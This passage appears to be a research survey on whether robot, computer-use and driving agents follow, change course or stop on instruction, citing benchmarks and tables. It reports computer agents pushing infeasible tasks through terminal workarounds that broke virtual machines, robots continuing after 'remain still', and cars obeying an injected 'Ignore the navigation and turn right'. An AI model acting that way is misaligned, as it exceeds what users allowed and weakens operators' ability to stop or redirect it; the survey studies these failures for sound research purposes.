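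Some computer agents clearly overcomply. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) asked agents to create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, far more than the disk could hold. When this failed in the graphical interface, agents tried commands in the terminal, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. Habit doesn't easily explain why they looked for another way to do what the user asked. Across nine models, agents pursued contradictory or infeasible goals in 87.4% of tasks, but fully carried out the undesired actions in only 28.9%. The researchers had refined the tasks to provoke such behaviour reliably, so these rates are weak evidence about everyday use.

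The planners also seem too compliant. When GPT-5.4 failed to decline an instruction, it most often picked one of several possible objects without asking, and sometimes invented an object or a way around a contradiction. Yeke and colleagues found that more reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models decline less often, perhaps because it gave them more chances to find a workaround.

ConflictGUI gives less direct evidence of overcompliance. GPT-5 stopped far more often when the prompt told it to check for conflicts, and it did no worse on normal requests, so it could recognise many of the conflicts but had been accepting the requests without checking them. The prompt hardly changed UI-Venus's behaviour. Huang and colleagues suggest that the training of specialised screen agents puts more emphasis on producing executable actions, which could leave them with a habit of clicking. The benchmark can't show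 whether they have this habit because it has no blank instructions. Testing for it would require showing the agents the same screens without a request and counting how often they click.

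## Directing an agent while it works

A robot that starts without an order would be less of a problem if a person could easily redirect or stop it. Once it is moving, an operator can name a new target, give smaller commands, reword the request or say "stop". How well these work depends heavily on when the operator speaks, because even policies that follow almost every instruction at the start of a task can become hard to redirect about a second later.

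### When in a task the words matter

A policy receives the instruction with every action chunk but relies on it more for some chunks than for others. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages and gave them to OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. In the Goal suite's kitchen, success fell from about 98% to between 6% and 17%, close to what a robot would score by always doing the same task. In the Object suite, where the scene identifies the task, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97.6% of trials with French instructions.

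To find the steps that depend on the words, the researchers measured how much the predicted movement changes when a token changes slightly. They divided the average for word tokens by the average for image tokens. The steps with a high ratio tended to be those where a translated instruction altered the network's internal state most. At run time, they then pushed the internal state back towards states recorded with English instructions. These are π0.5's success rates, averaged over the nine languages:

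| Steps corrected | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 57.5% |
| A random selection | 65.4% |
| The language-sensitive steps | 81.1% |
| All steps | 80.5% |

Correcting the other steps as well brought no further improvement, which is good evidence that the words have most of their effect in a limited part of the task, probably including the choice of target. In a sample of 100 failures, 53 first went wrong while the arm was moving to its target and 18 during the grasp. Reaching may account for more of these failures partly because it comes first in nearly every task.

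### Changing the target

Dong and colleagues kept each instruction the same throughout a trial. *DeRail* (2026) tests what happens when it changes. A policy begins one of the ten Goal tasks, and after a fixed number of steps the researchers replace the instruction with another. They also discard any unused movements from the old chunk and clear the policy's memory if it has one, so the old instruction can't linger. Each result after a switch comes from 90 trials, one for every ordered pair of tasks:

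| Policy | Normal success | Switch after 10 steps | After 15 | After 20 | After 25 | After 25, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 41.1% | 22.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 15.6% |
| π0 | 95.8% | 72.2% | 32.2% | 30.0% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| π0.5 | 98.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% | 52.2% | 34.4% | 44.4% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.0% | 82.2% | 56.7% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 34.4% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.2% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 67.8% | 58.9% | 65.6% |

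The simulation runs at 20 steps per second, so 25 steps take only 1.25 seconds. In the same kitchen, policies follow nearly every new instruction given at the start.

Much of the change comes from the demonstrations. In every one, a gripper that is just above the bowl goes on to grasp it, so partway through a reach the instruction is nearly as redundant as it is in Object.

*Causeway* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of influence by stopping policies partway through a task and comparing the movements they predicted for the old and new instructions. By the time the gripper was about to touch an object, the difference had shrunk to between a tenth and a hundredth of its starting value in all three models tested. The researchers also ran OpenVLA-OFT from these positions with each of ten instructions. At the start of the task, it could reach the right object for all ten. When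 it was about to grasp the bowl, only the four instructions about the bowl still worked, and when it was about to grasp some other objects, only one did.

The steering in the last column of the table resembles the guidance methods that exaggerate the effect of an instruction, but it compares two instructions instead of comparing one with none. In its simplest form, the robot carries out

a = a_new + w(a_new − a_old)

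where a_new and a_old are the movements predicted for the new and old instructions. Suppose the gripper is close to a red block when the person asks for the blue one on its left. The policy would move 5 cm right for "red" and 3 cm right for "blue". With w = 2, the result is 3 + 2 × (3 − 5) = −1, or 1 cm left.

The full version of the method in *DeRail* steers away from every task whose demonstrations pass close to the gripper, most strongly from the closest, so it needs recordings of all the candidate tasks. On a real arm with a red and a blue block, it raised π0's successful switches from 22 to 52 in 80 trials. The simple version needs only the previous instruction, which the system already has. In a second simulator, the simple version raised π0's success rate from 6.7% to 35.4%, and the full version raised it to 45.4%.

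Wang and colleagues instead bring the arm back to a position from which the new task is familiar. They take this position from the demonstrations and adjust the network's internal activity until the predicted movement heads there. The policy then continues by itself. Over 71 pairs of tasks with different objects, this raised success rates from 3–26% to 47–65%, depending on the model. An ordinary motion controller could also move the arm back, so an operator might get much of the benefit by returning it to its home position before giving a new command.

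*SwitchVLA* (2025) instead trains the policy to handle changes in instructions. It divides demonstrations into phases based on the robot's contact with objects, and the policy learns to go forward, back out or move on to the next task. Backing out matters if the robot is already holding something.

### Coaching and two-level control

A person can also avoid having to make large corrections by giving one short command at a time. *Yell At Your Robot* (2024) used spoken corrections to improve a robot's behaviour while it worked. Ai and colleagues later coached π0.7 through three kitchen tasks: loading an air fryer, unloading it and toasting a bagel. These tasks take up to five minutes, and asking for the whole task at once didn't work. With commands such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer", π0.7 did far better than earlier models from the same company, which made very little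 progress with the same kind of coaching. Pictures of the next goal improved its results further.

Ai and colleagues also used the coaching commands to train a second model to issue the next command, and on five tasks the resulting system roughly matched a live coach. Nobody had to steer the arm by remote control to provide new demonstrations. The company reports success rates of 60% to 80% on unseen tasks, or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, compared with over 90% for many familiar ones. "Unseen" is used loosely here, because related recordings turned up in the training data.

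The upper level of this arrangement, usually a language model or VLM, interprets the person's request and the scene and sends a short command to the movement policy below it. A new command doesn't take effect at once. On most of its robots, π0.7 carries out 15 or 25 steps of each action chunk at 50 steps per second, so up to 0.3 or 0.5 seconds can pass before the robot starts computing the next chunk, and the computation adds to the delay. A separate process produces the goal picture, so the policy could briefly have the new command and the old picture.

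Using two levels helps with requests that need interpretation, but the lower policy can still fall back on a visual habit. If the policy always fetches ketchup from a certain table, it will do so even when the upper model correctly sends "pick up the milk." The upper model can detect the error and send another command, but rewording won't help if the words don't affect which object the policy picks.

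General-purpose language models can take over more of a robot's control. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. It also found that newer models are much better at adjusting their strategies and turning what they see into suitable actions. General-purpose models may be less tied to habits learned from a set of robot demonstrations, but completing tasks doesn't show whether they would change course or stop when asked. That needs separate tests, especially since computer agents built on language models sometimes pursue a request too persistently.

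### What people leave unsaid

Coaching works partly because the coach has learned to give explicit commands. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, studied how people phrase requests without such practice. Fifty participants watched demonstrations of 15 tasks and wrote the instruction they would give another person. They wrote an average of 9.1 words for tasks with one manipulation, such as moving a banana to a bowl, and 15.8 words for tasks with three or more. The ratio of manipulations they expressed separately to manipulations required fell from 1.00 to 0.21. For example, people asked someone to put all the yellow objects in a bin without naming each object.

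The researchers then ran π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks with different kinds of instruction. A fully explicit one succeeded in 38.0% of trials. The losses below compare each change with the explicit version of the same tasks:

| Change | Example | Loss in success |
|---|---|---|
| Describe something by its surroundings | "the bin on the left" | 2.8 points |
| State the result, not the action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 4.5 points |
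| Group several objects under one verb | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 7.6 points |
| Describe a whole set | "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" | 10.4 points |
| Leave out objects or destinations | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 11.1 points |
| State only the purpose | "I want to clear the table" | 15.2 points |

The policy was fairly good at working out which object a phrase referred to, but much worse at working out what the task was or dividing it into steps. People leave out more of this information as tasks get longer, which is when the policies need it most. However, the participants were writing for another person, and would probably be more explicit with a robot that kept failing.

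Better wording would solve only part of the problem, since most of the fully explicit instructions failed too. Giving the same explicit commands one at a time raised success for all three policies in the study, with π0-FAST rising from 8.2% to 19.5%. Returning the arm to its home position between commands raised π0.5's success by another 11.8 points. This supports the finding by Wang and colleagues that a policy may fail at a task it knows because the previous task left the arm in an unfamiliar position.

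### Translating a request for the policy

A builder can add a model that rewrites requests for the policy, so people don't have to learn which phrases work. Shodiev, Kachaev and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Grounder*, trained a VLM to do this. Given the scene and the request, it writes one new command, which the policy uses for the whole task. For example, "Put champagne glass on plate" might work better if the command calls the object "the tall white glass". During training, which leaves the policy unchanged, the VLM proposes several commands for the same request, the robot tries each, and the VLM becomes more likely to write the kind that led to success.

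Translating the request raised average success from 18.3% to 40.0% for π0 and from 24.4% to 63.9% for OpenVLA on seven kinds of task in which the robot had to put an object on the board with the right symbol. Some of this gain comes from more than rewording, because the translator can identify which board shows a given traffic sign and describe that board by its colour or position. When π0 only had to find a colour, translation made almost no difference (45.3% before and 44.8% after).

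In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) let the translator revise its command as the scene changes. In one example, a person took a green cube out of the correct basket. Without the translator, π0.5 picked the cube up again but put it in the wrong basket. With the translator, the robot received a new command naming the right basket and recovered. Across their simulated tests, revising commands during the task gave 75.0% success, compared with 71.3% for a single rewording at the start.

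Translating a request can also lower the success rate. Jeong and colleagues trained the system to predict from the first image whether translation would help, and to pass on the original request if not. At first, it still translated in 38.9% of the simulated cases where doing so lowered success, and in 61.1% of such cases on a real arm. They then collected examples of harmful translation and had the system translate only when the predicted gain exceeded a threshold, set above the predicted gains for 90% of those examples. This cut the rates to 9.3% in simulation and 2.2% on the real arm. The method limits the rate to about 10% only if new situations resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

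"Harmful" here means the robot completes the task less often. It doesn't cover a translator that changes what the person meant. Both systems learn from whether the robot completed the task, so training doesn't teach them to preserve anything the success check leaves out. If someone says "put the glass on the plate, but don't touch the candle", a translator could drop the second half and still earn full reward. It could also replace an ambiguous "cup" with "the red cup" when the robot should have asked which cup the person meant. Showing the person the translated command before the robot moves would catch some of these errors, but it would add a delay.

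### Commands to a car

Some driving agents also take instructions in ordinary language. Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026), in *ICR-Drive*, tested two of them, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in the simulator CARLA. They kept the route, weather and traffic the same and changed only the text, with eight versions of each kind per route. A left-turn instruction could become a paraphrase, a vague "Make a turn up ahead", a sentence with typos, or a misleading "Ignore the navigation and turn right." The driving score, out of 100, combines how much of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic offences:

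| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, long routes | BEVDriver, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Ambiguous | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| With typos and other noise | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

On short routes, the misleading commands roughly halved both scores, so the text affects where these cars go. This makes sense at a junction, where the view alone doesn't determine the turn. But a car that turns right when told to ignore the navigation is following the latest instruction, even though it comes from the wrong source. Giving the text more weight would make that error worse. The system needs a way to check who is entitled to change the route.

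The other rows are harder to interpret. An ambiguous command leaves out the direction, so no driver could reliably follow it. On long routes, LMDrive scored 9.4 points higher with noisy text than with the original, which suggests that chance or the particular wording has a large effect. Safety scores can also be misleading when an agent doesn't finish the route. With ambiguous commands on short routes, BEVDriver incurred fewer penalties, but the share of the route it completed fell from 81.3% to 62.0%.

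### Saying "stop" and cutting the power

Few researchers have tested whether a policy stops when told to, but *DeRail* includes one such test. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with "remain still" from the start, five policies still completed the original LIBERO tasks in 19.3% to 60.3% of trials. Those policies had never learned how to respond to the phrase, so the researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short recordings in which the arm stayed still. When given the instruction mid-task, the trained policy often kept moving, and it tended to grasp an object if the gripper was already near one. More recordings of stopping near objects might help, but the scene can still override a learned stop instruction, as it can any other instruction.

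Prohibitions have also received little attention. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) examines negated instructions, but tests in which a person says "not that one" while the robot is reaching are hard to find. In tests by Jang and colleagues, the instruction "if no task is given do not move" did not keep any policy still, which gives some reason to doubt that policies would obey a prohibition given mid-task.

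A two-level system can avoid the problem by handling "stop" outside the movement policy. *VITA-E* (2025) reports that its robot made an emergency stop in all 30 trials, and attributes this to a two-model design that can interrupt the system immediately. The robot switched tasks on request in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, the VLM didn't recognise the new request as a command and only replied in words. It could fail in the same way if a user phrased "stop" unusually. Thirty successes are also weak evidence that a safety function is reliable, because a system that fails one time in ten would pass all 30 trials about 4% of the time.

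A hardware stop works without a microphone, speech recognition or a neural network. Under ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, an emergency stop overrides the robot's other controls and cuts power to its drives. The stop lasts until someone resets it by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the robot. So the robot can't resume a habit with its next chunk of actions, as it could if it treated a spoken "stop" as just another instruction.

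The guarantee covers only the drives. An arm still needs some distance to brake, and a gripper that loses power may drop what it holds unless its builders designed it to keep its grip. A humanoid that balances on powered legs can fall when it loses power, so its builders also need a controlled way to bring it to rest.
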